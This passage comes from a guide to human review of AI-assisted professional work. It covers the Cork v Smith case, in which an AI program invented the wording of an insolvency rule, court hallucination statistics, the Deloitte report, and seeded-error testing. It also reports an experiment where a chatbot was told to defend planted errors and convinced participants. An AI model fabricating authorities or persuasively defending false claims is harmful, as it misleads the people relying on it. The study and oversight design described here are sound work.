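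Nobody can do all this for every draft, but a second trial suggests one way to direct attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a coloured light based on the judgement of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9.

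Unlike a general warning, the coloured light varied from case to case. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the light rather than the accuracy figure. As in Yazan's experiment, the researchers planted the errors, so the other models would probably catch fewer of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

### When the client brings the AI's answer

Clients now arrive with advice from chatbots. In a survey of British accountants and bookkeepers, 31% said they found mistakes caused by AI advice in clients' accounts every week, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The most common mistakes concerned business expenses (46%) and VAT (41%). An accounting software company commissioned the survey, which counts only errors that accountants noticed and attributed to AI, so it can't show how often the chatbots were right.

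A client's AI analysis combines several of the errors in the table. It relies on the client's version of the facts, the client probably hasn't opened any sources it cites, and the client already believes it. In medicine, according to the Columbia article, the doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of the chatbot's diagnosis.

The professional can first ask for the documents and the client's account of events, form a provisional view, and then read the chatbot's answer. They can also ask to see what the client typed. A question such as "Why can I deduct my car?" shows that the client assumed the car was deductible, and the accountant can then ask how much of the driving is for work. Nobody has tested this routine with clients, but it applies Xu's finding about the order of information to advice from someone else's AI.

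The accountant should still read the client's analysis, because it may contain a fact the client forgot to mention or a tax relief the accountant overlooked. Dismissing it because it came from a chatbot would repeat the mistake of the auditors who discounted good advice. Xu suggests that health chatbots should help patients arrive with questions instead of conclusions, and an accountant could ask clients to do the same.

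## Checks an organisation can put in place

A careful professional can spend an hour reviewing one AI draft, but a law firm, hospital or public office may send out hundreds of documents a month. Such an organisation needs checks that still work when the author is junior, the reviewer is busy and the draft reads well. Many organisations already have such checks in their written policies, but a recent English case shows that these policies can have little effect.

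### How an invented rule got past two supervisors

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen reconstructs the case from witness statements and 59 pages of chat transcripts. The law firm Pinsent Masons had applied to the High Court for a routine order replacing an insolvency practitioner who was changing firms. The draft order also released him from liability, and on 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to do that for liquidations. A junior solicitor asked an AI program the firm was piloting. Its output stated that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave the power expressly. When the solicitor asked for the exact words, the program produced a convincing paragraph, but the real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply.

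The same reply included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The junior solicitor apparently did not, and emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed. On 30 March the partner in charge took the quotation at face value and replied that the draft letter looked "good to go". An hour later the associate read it only briefly, because the partner had already checked it. The junior solicitor asked the program about the wording again, got more warnings, removed the quotation marks and sent the letter.

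The judge was surprised to learn of a rule he had never noticed, so he looked it up on the legislation website and found that it didn't exist. When the court asked for an explanation, the junior solicitor pasted the real rule into the program, and its reply recommended admitting the error. Instead the firm told the court that the text had been a "summary conclusion", which on the evidence was also untrue. The associate approved that letter, and the partner apparently never saw it. (The judge had no statement from the junior solicitor and made no final findings of fact.)

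The firm had a written policy, a qualified author and two supervisors, but nobody opened the official copy of the rule, which was free online, until the letter reached the court.

### Before anyone reviews the draft

The first check is a rule against using AI for work where a mistake would do serious harm and nobody in the organisation could catch it. The Mondaq commentary on vanishing caveats contrasts an internal meeting summary with a tax opinion, and a rule could sensibly allow AI for the first and forbid it for the second. The organisation would lose the good work AI would have done on the forbidden tasks.

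Rules that ban a particular product are less useful, because other products can also invent material. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries in it involving lawyers, of which 117 named the tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 named a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that banned only ChatGPT would still have been at risk.

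A requirement that a qualified person check AI-assisted work becomes a formality when staff keep using AI without saying so, or when it relies on checking habits that don't suit AI. Pinsent Masons' policy required a qualified person to check such work "in the usual way". That approach failed because supervisors usually trust a qualified solicitor to copy a rule correctly.

An organisation can record what the AI contributed to each document, which takes a line or two. With such a record, the two supervisors would have known that accepting this quotation required more trust than usual. Both told the court they had not known about the AI. Judge Mullen thought the first letter would probably not have gone out as it did if the junior solicitor had told them about the program and its warnings.

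A note that AI was used loses its value once every document carries one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that labelled changes to its code as created by AI. By the end of the study, about 90% of changes had the label, so it could tell reviewers little about where to look. It is more useful to record what the AI did, such as "found the rule", "drafted from my notes" or "shortened the client letter", and which parts a person has since checked.

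The next check is to require a source for each claim. This catches invented sources and, if somebody reads the real ones, misused sources too. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in American court cases. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% the quotation was false. A clerk who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed nearly half of these errors.

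Checking sources takes a lot of time. At five minutes a claim and ten claims a document, an office that produces 1,000 documents a month would need 833 hours a month. If it checked only the two claims in each document on which the conclusion depends, it would need 167.

This check can also fail when everybody follows it. The letter in Cork gave the rule's wording next to the claim, but that wording came from the AI, so the author has to copy the text from the official source and attach the page. The AI had suggested attaching an extract from the rule, and anyone who tried would have found nothing to attach.

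### Second readers and specialists

Suppose that an office writes 1,000 memos a month and that 3% of the drafts are bad enough to harm a client who follows them. A reader who catches half of those 30 leaves 15. What a second reader adds depends on how often she would catch a fault on her own (c) and how often she simply accepts the first reader's approval (d):

bad memos left = 15 × [1 − (1 − d) × c]

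If the second reader also catches half and never defers, 7.5 bad memos are left. If she defers nine times in ten, 14.25 are left, and the office has paid for two readers to get almost the same result as one. In Cork, the associate deferred to the partner, who deferred to the junior solicitor.

Hiding the first verdict reduces d to zero, but it does not make the readers fully independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that half the bad memos have obvious faults, which any reader catches 80% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which any reader catches 20% of the time. Each reader still catches half overall. But 12 of the 15 bad memos that the first reader misses have subtle faults, so a second reader who doesn't know the first verdict will miss most of them too.

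| Second check | Bad memos left |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Reader who defers nine times in ten | 14.25 |
| Reader who has not seen the verdict, half of the faults subtle | 10.2 |
| Reader who has not seen the verdict, all faults equally hard | 7.5 |
| Specialist who reads only the subtle kind and catches 80% | 5.4 |

At 20 minutes a memo, each reader spends 333 hours a month. That is 22 hours for each bad memo the first reader catches, and at least 44 for each one the second catches. Readers also query good memos. If each reader queries 5% of them, each raises about 49 needless queries a month, and some will lead the office to change correct advice. A second reading of every memo makes sense where a bad one would cost the client far more than a week of somebody's work is worth, but is hard to justify for routine letters.

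The second reading becomes a formality when the second reader can tell what the first one decided, for example from comments left in the margin or a file name ending in "approved". Even when they can't tell, two people who each know the other is also checking may read less carefully. It helps if the second reader gets a clean copy and writes down a verdict before the two compare notes.

An AI model is a much cheaper second reader than a person, but it adds least when the first reader was also an AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Of the points that only the AI raised, 81.8% were correct. Overlap in what reviewers notice is not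 quite the same as overlap in what they miss, but these figures are a reason to pair an AI with a person rather than with another AI.

A New York trademark case shows the weakness of relying on AI review alone. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. After later filings contained more false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial.

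Specialist referral deals with the subtle faults. In the example, it works better than a general second reader and costs less, because the specialist reads only some of the memos. But if the author decides which memos to send, he will refer the ones he finds difficult and keep those whose difficulties he hasn't noticed. A list of topics that always go to a specialist, such as any tax figure in an employment settlement, does not depend on his noticing. Referral works less well when the specialist gets a narrow question that already contains the mistaken assumption. For example, a specialist asked "Is 10% the right rate for a sale in June?" may say yes, when he might otherwise have asked whether the sale will happen in June.

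Named sign-off is the last check before release. It catches faults only indirectly, by giving one person the job of confirming that the other checks took place and the power to stop the document if they did not. This takes a few minutes if the sources are attached and much longer if they aren't. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York case in which sign-off had failed completely. The lawyer had let others use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief carried his typed signature and a leftover line from the AI offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text".

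### When output grows faster than review

All of these checks take people's time, and AI increases the amount there is to check. From January 2024 to April 2026, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told his engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally examines before they take effect.

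Output per engineer had roughly doubled by April 2026. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
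| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The reviewers put in no less effort, but they had many more pull requests to review. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

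The quality of the code did not visibly decline. Developers later had to reverse a slightly smaller share of changes, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to make a repair than to add a new feature. This may mean that many of the earlier human reviews had achieved little and that the company was right to hand them to software. Or the damage may take longer to show, since these measures don't capture security holes or code that nobody understands any more. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and programmers can run automatic tests on their code, which nobody can do with legal or medical advice.

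In the memo office, the same growth would do clear harm if the fault rate stayed at 3%. The office would write 3,100 memos, 93 of them bad, but its readers would have time to check only 1,500 with the usual care. If they did that and let the rest through, about 70 bad memos would go out instead of 15. About 70 would also go out if they skimmed all 3,100 and caught a quarter of the faults instead of half. If they kept reading 1,500 carefully, the fault rate in the drafts would have to fall to about 0.6% to bring the number back to 15.

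An organisation that cannot hire more readers has to choose which documents to leave unread, or the choice will depend on who was busy that day. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keeping track of what people no longer look at. A hospital might let appointment letters through unreviewed but have a person check anything that states a dose. Slower review also delays good changes. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval.

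### After release

Sampling means picking released documents at random and checking them thoroughly. It can catch faults that every earlier check missed, and it covers documents that nobody had time to read, but it comes too late for a client who has already acted on the advice. Checking a sample of 100 memos at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours.

A clean sample proves less than a manager might hope. If a share f of memos is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is about

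(1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 100 memos will contain no bad ones 5% of the time if 3% of all memos are bad, and 37% of the time if 1% are. At the 1% rate, an office that lets ten bad memos through every month will often see a perfect sample. These figures assume that the checker recognises every bad memo. If she catches only half, the sample will look clean 22% of the time at a 3% fault rate.

Clean results also tend to weaken the check. A manager who sees several in a row may cut the sample to 30, which contains no bad memo 40% of the time even at a fault rate of 3%. Sampling also loses its point when somebody picks the documents by hand, or when the original reader marks her own work. (The next section explains how to test whether reviewers notice faults at all.)

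Near misses are errors that somebody catches before they do harm. Reporting them takes a few minutes and can be embarrassing, but it helps the organisation see where a tool or procedure fails repeatedly. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. The clerk's check had worked, but the lawyer treated the invented quotations as if they were typing errors. A reporting rule should have made him check every other quotation in the brief and tell anyone else using the tool in the same way.

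The associate in Cork had a similar chance when the court sent its second email. She later accepted that she should have taken the email to the partner, and Judge Mullen wrote that a true explanation and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs. American courts have taken the same view. In one decision that Vaquill quotes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. People stop reporting mistakes if the first person to admit one gets the blame, and reporting becomes a formality if managers collect the reports and change nothing.

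### Errors that outsiders found

Charlotin's database lists errors that reached a court. According to Vaquill, it held 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American ones, up from a total of 1,398 in a copy from May. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

Nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble, so these numbers can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. The true number of errors must be higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that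 most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

An opponent in court is an unreliable second reader, even though he gains by finding mistakes. The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a Californian couple's dispute over a Labrador, in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them in its own filings, including a draft order that a judge signed. Each repetition made the cases look better established, though looking them up at any stage would have exposed them. The Cork application was uncontested, and the judge thought the lack of an opponent left the court especially exposed.

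Outside the courts, it may be nobody's job to check for errors. In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, the report appeared in July 2025 with references to academic works that do not exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors. The second footnote of Deloitte's original statement, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, cited one of these works, a book about administrative justice.

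DEWR had cleared the report in a hurry. In an email of 1 July 2025, it proposed to send its comments by the end of the next day and have Deloitte review the edits the day after. This schedule left time to correct wording but hardly any to open the sources, though the email does not show what anyone had checked earlier. When a journalist passed on the academic's concerns in August, a DEWR official asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

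A corrected version appeared on 3 October 2025. On its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR records further corrections on 3 February 2026, seven months after the report was finished. Deloitte also disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, which DEWR had licensed and hosted, according to Accounting Times. Rudge called the errors AI hallucinations, and that is the most likely explanation, but Deloitte did not confirm it at the time. DEWR maintains that the recommendations are unaffected.

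Deloitte refunded $97,587 of the $440,000 contract, or 22%. The figure comes from The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a hostile press release reporting what officials told a Senate hearing. The officials also said that the Finance Department had learned of the errors from the media.

Deloitte should have caught the false references by attaching a source to each claim, and the department could have caught them by looking up ten references at random. In a hypothetical list of 140 references with 14 false entries, a random sample of ten would include at least one false entry about 66% of the time. If the first version had disclosed the use of AI, the department would have had a reason to check. Rudge found the errors because he knew the field, and an outside specialist reading the draft in June might have found them too.

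### What courts, professions and the EU require

In Ayinde, a 2025 case that Judge Mullen quotes, the High Court said that English lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as the two supervisors in Cork did without knowing it. The High Court told managing partners and others in charge to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask whether they had. Under the solicitors' code of conduct, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. According to Slaughter and May, a tribunal added in a later case, Munir, that failing to supervise AI use is likely to lead to a referral to the regulator.

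Some rules in England are still changing. CMS reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, is consulting on how open lawyers must be about using AI in court documents. Regulatory bodies have concluded that nobody should use AI to produce trial witness statements.

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it under a rule that long predates AI. The judge in the trademark case held that citing cases without reading them would have broken this rule even if the lawyer's explanation were true. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which Vaquill quotes, requires law firm managers to set clear policies on AI, but lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. Courts differ on whether to add a special rule. One federal appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.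 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

Accountants are drawing the same lesson from Cork. Menzies (2026), in *AI in practice*, told members of the Scottish accountancy body ICAS that technology does not reduce their responsibility for accuracy. The Mondaq commentary raises the opposite possibility, that clients may one day sue a professional for not using an AI tool that would have found the mistake, so banning AI altogether may not protect an organisation from complaints.

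The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance through staff and product design. Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, originally required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to make sure their staff understand it well enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening this into a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. The article was amended in 2026, so organisations should read the amended text rather than rely on older guides.

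Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A firm that drafts memos with a general chatbot will usually fall outside Article 14.

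Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since general warnings achieved little in the experiments on novices. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is close to having a second reader who has not seen the first verdict, but the Act requires it for hardly anything else.

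### Does a human signature catch errors or only assign blame?

Nearly all these duties leave a person responsible for the result. Critics object that this person may be there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs responsibility for a system they had little control over, much as part of a car absorbs a collision. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, so the policies make a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer.

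In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for the invented legal authorities it cited. The judge found that he too had broken the rules of conduct but fined only his two colleagues. Because his name was on the brief, the court knew whom to ask about the errors, but he had been in no position to find them.

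The incentives help explain why signers skim. What a careful reading is worth to the signer personally is roughly the chance that the memo is bad, times the chance that she would catch the fault, times the chance that it would otherwise come to light and cost her something, times that cost. In the memo office, 1.5% of memos are still bad after the first reader, and she would catch half of those. Suppose that one undetected error in ten comes back to her, at a cost of $3,000, which Vaquill gives as the median sum in American cases where lawyers had to pay. Then

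0.015 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $2.25

for 20 minutes' work. If a bad memo costs the client $20,000, the same reading is worth $150 to the client. A signer who thinks only of fines will skim, even though the reading is worth doing. Conscience and the fear of losing a licence raise her figure, perhaps by a lot, but an employer who also expects 50 signatures a day pushes the other way.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that going without it is worse, because nobody would have the authority to hold a document back and a harmed client would have nobody to ask. Blame doesn't always fall on the most junior person either. In Cork, Judge Mullen publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the associate but left the junior solicitor unnamed, partly because he had not heard from that solicitor. Since Ayinde, English courts can also look beyond whoever signed and ask whether the firm's leaders put proper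 measures in place.

Requiring a signature helps only if the signer can do the job. She needs the sources in front of her, enough time to open the important ones, and permission to refuse a memo without having to justify the delay. An organisation can use its own records to see whether she is catching bad memos. If 15 reach her each month and she catches half of them on average, she would send none back only about once in 33,000 months. If she has refused nothing for months, either the drafts are much better than estimated or she is not reading them. Until the organisation knows which, it should assume she catches none when it estimates how many bad memos reach its clients.

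## Measuring whether the checks work

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers catch bad memos only by comparing their decisions with the truth. It needs to measure how often reviewers accept right advice (a in the accuracy formula in the first section) and how often they reject wrong advice (r).

### Figures that mislead

Staff's trust in the AI is the easiest thing to measure, but people don't always act on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because it tends to agree with them. The students in Bo's study rated the chatbot that confirmed their errors as highly as the one that corrected them, so a survey would not have shown the difference between the two.

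How often a reviewer agrees with an AI does not show whether the reviewer can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 90 are right. One reviewer accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another reads none of them, rejects every tenth answer and accepts the rest, which means accepting about 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Both reviewers agree with the AI 90% of the time.

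The number of errors found is also hard to interpret. Reviewers who report 18 bad memos in a month have done very well if there were 20 and badly if there were 60. If they report 25 the next month, either the reviewing has improved or the drafts have got worse.

### Audits and seeded errors

An office can get the two figures by auditing a random sample of both rejected and released items. A specialist works out the right answer for each item without knowing the reviewer's decision, and the office then compares that answer with the decision.

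The office from the previous section writes 1,000 memos a month, 30 of them bad. If its reviewers catch 60% of the bad memos and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, they will reject 115 memos, of which only 18 are bad, and accept 885, of which 12 are bad. An auditor who checks all the rejected memos will learn a lot about needless rejections. But if she checks 200 of the accepted ones, she can expect to find only two or three of the 12 bad memos that got through. Even if she sampled from all the memos written, both accepted and rejected, she would have to check about 1,330 to find 40 bad ones, which would take over 440 hours at 20 minutes each.

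Seeding gets around this shortage. Someone places known errors in the work and counts how many the reviewers catch. The catch rate helps estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and find 18 real ones in the same month, there were probably about 30 real errors in total, so about 12 got through. This assumes that the real errors were as easy to catch as the seeded ones.

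### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have long tested their staff this way. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Regulations in many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

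*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. The software added a false threat to about 3% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and learned immediately whether the threat was false. If it was, she examined the bag again without it.

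The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who caught more of the false threats also did better in these covert tests. Those with a catch rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the false ones, so their scores with false threats overstated how well they found real ones.

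It is less clear whether seeding false threats makes screeners better at their job. There are good reasons to expect that it does, since people tend to overlook rare targets, and false threats make targets less rare and provide regular feedback. Screeners caught more false threats over the years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had started to recognise the pictures. The study also had no comparison group working without false threats. Maguire and Dunn had earlier put the question of improvement at the centre of an American test plan for machines that scan checked baggage. The evidence from this airport supports seeding as a way to measure performance, but does not show that seeding improves performance.

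The data also had a gap that an office should avoid. The software counted the bags screeners rejected but could not separate false alarms from other rejections, many of which were for items like oversized bottles of liquid. A screener who became suspicious of every bag would therefore have seemed to improve.

Seeding can also show when reviewers start to miss things. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which detection of false threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. The ten-minute figure may not apply to reading memos, but an office could compare how many seeded errors reviewers catch early and late in a long session.

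### Designing a test for an office

The seeded errors should be realistic and of several kinds, such as invented sources, outdated rules and missing caveats. The office can reuse errors that reviewers or clients found in earlier work. It should report the results for each kind separately. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 invented sources but only 6 of 20 missing caveats, the overall rate of 60% hides that most missing caveats reach the client.

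The test also needs sound items, to show how often reviewers reject good work. A specialist has to confirm that these are sound, or a reviewer who spots a real fault in one will be marked as raising a false alarm. If one memo in five contains a seeded error, reviewers will soon notice, so the office should spread the errors through ordinary work. At the airport's rate of 3%, seeding 40 errors would take about 1,330 memos, or six weeks' output. The sound items can be a random sample of the ordinary memos from the same weeks.

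Reviewers should know that some memos contain seeded errors, but not which ones. The airport's screeners knew the software was monitoring them. A secret test could make staff feel tricked and less willing to report their own mistakes. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully, but they have to do so for every memo because they can't tell which ones are part of it.

Above all, no seeded error may reach a client. Missing a false bomb on a screen endangers nobody, but a memo with a false tax rate could cost somebody a lot of money. The office should therefore plant errors only in copies that its systems cannot send, and store the originals separately. Before release, a named person should confirm that the original is being sent. A reviewer also has to read that original, because someone who has found the seeded error may stop looking for real ones. Buser and colleagues warn of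 a similar problem at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no false threat.

An office should be slow to judge individuals by these scores. Psychologists call a score's reliability the share of the differences between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long should have

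r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

At the airport, screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after an average of 125 false threats per screener, and 0.8 after 214. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. If the same relationship holds for memos, and 40 seeded errors are split among ten reviewers, each reviewer would see four and the reliability would be about 0.07. Differences between their scores would be almost entirely due to luck, so a test of this size can only assess the office as a whole.

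### A worked example

Suppose the office runs such a test with 40 seeded errors and 160 sound memos. It then runs a campaign warning staff about AI mistakes and repeats the test with new memos.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Sound memos wrongly rejected | 16 of 160 (10%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

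The first catch rate is uncertain because it is based on only 40 errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%.

The last row gives d′, the measure of discrimination from the first section, which is z(hits) − z(false alarms). Here a hit is a seeded error that a reviewer catches, and a false alarm is a sound memo that a reviewer rejects. Before the campaign, this is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. Afterwards it is z(0.75) − z(0.20) = 0.67 + 0.84, which is again about 1.5. (The first section counted accepting right advice as a hit. That gives the same d′.)

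On these figures, the campaign made staff object on weaker grounds but left them no better at telling a bad memo from a sound one. A manager who looked only at the catches would miss this and call the campaign a success. The experiments on general warnings give little reason to expect more from a campaign like this.

However, the test is too small to prove that discrimination stayed the same. The rise in catches could be luck, although the rise in needless rejections probably isn't. By a rough calculation, the true d′ could have fallen or risen by as much as 0.7. The office would need around 200 seeded errors and 800 sound memos in each round to narrow that range to about 0.3 either way. The measure is also reliable only if reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for sound and faulty memos. Otherwise, d′ can change even when reviewers have only become more cautious.

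### When being warier is worth it

Greater suspicion can still pay if missed errors are much more costly than needless rejections. Let π be the share of memos that are bad, M the cost of missing one, and R the cost of rejecting a sound one. The campaign raised catches by 15 percentage points and false rejections by 10, so it was worth having if

π × 0.15 × M > (1 − π) × 0.10 × R

In a month with 1,000 memos, 3% of them bad, the campaign leads reviewers to catch 4.5 more bad memos and reject 97 more sound ones. It therefore pays off only if missing a bad memo costs at least about 22 times as much as rejecting a sound one. If a bad memo costs the client $20,000, the extra catches save $90,000, and the campaign pays off as long as each needless rejection costs less than about $930.

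The cost of a needless rejection depends on what happens next. If the author spends half an hour with the sources and confirms that the memo was right, the cost is far below $930. But suppose one needless rejection in ten leads the office to replace right advice with wrong advice, which also costs a client $20,000. The average needless rejection then costs $2,000, and the campaign does more harm than good.

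The calculation has to use the real share of bad memos. In the test, 40 of the 200 memos were bad, and with that share M would only have to be 2.7 times R. Using the test's share would make caution look far more attractive than it is.

A check that improves discrimination avoids most of this trade-off. Suppose the office attaches the official source to each important claim instead of running a campaign, and the catch rate rises to 75% while the false rejection rate stays at 10%. Then d′ rises to about 2.0, and the only drawback is the extra time the check takes.

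### What researchers measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* searched for experiments that had measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found 22. Many used several measures.

| Measure | Experiments | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 | Final decisions that are right |
| Agreement | 8 | Final decisions that match the AI's |
| Switching | 8 | Disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer |
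| Overreliance | 13 | Acceptance of wrong advice |
| Underreliance | 8 | Rejection of right advice |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | How often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | How often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong |

More of these experiments measured overreliance than underreliance. When researchers measure only overreliance, anything that makes people more suspicious looks like progress.

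Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two "relative" measures in 2023 to exclude cases where a person and an AI independently reach the same right answer, because such agreement does not show that the person can judge advice. The rates at which Chanda's dermatologists switched and held firm are examples of these measures.

Researchers still disagree about some cases, such as when someone starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. An older approach counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer's excludes it because the AI changed nothing. Schemmer's measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. But a novice often has no first answer, and a reviewer usually receives a finished draft. The two simple rates are therefore more practical for an office, even though they count some coincidental agreement with the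 AI.

An overreliance rate also depends on its denominator. The review's formula divides the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice by all initial disagreements with the AI. Suppose there are 100 disagreements, and people give way in a fifth of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. If there were 50 such cases, the formula gives 10%. If there were only 10, it gives 2%, although people were just as easily misled. Dividing by the number of such cases instead gives 20% both times.

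Twenty of the experiments used lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. Their figures are a poor guide to how well a firm's own reviewers will do, so the firm has good reason to run its own test.

### Signs in how people work

Monitoring people's behaviour would be easier than testing them, if it revealed overreliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 participants who used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and told it to defend them. They used software to group similar stretches of activity, and looked for groups in which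 people had adopted unusually many or few of the errors.

People who adopted many of the chatbot's errors pasted long passages five or six times a minute without editing them, went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, and moved around the page in large jumps. Those who adopted few errors tended to read the task first and edit what they pasted.

Nine participants paused for a long time and then asked the chatbot a follow-up question, a pattern that appeared only in groups with high overreliance. One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." An office that counted follow-up questions as evidence of careful checking could therefore mistake a sign of overreliance for scrutiny.

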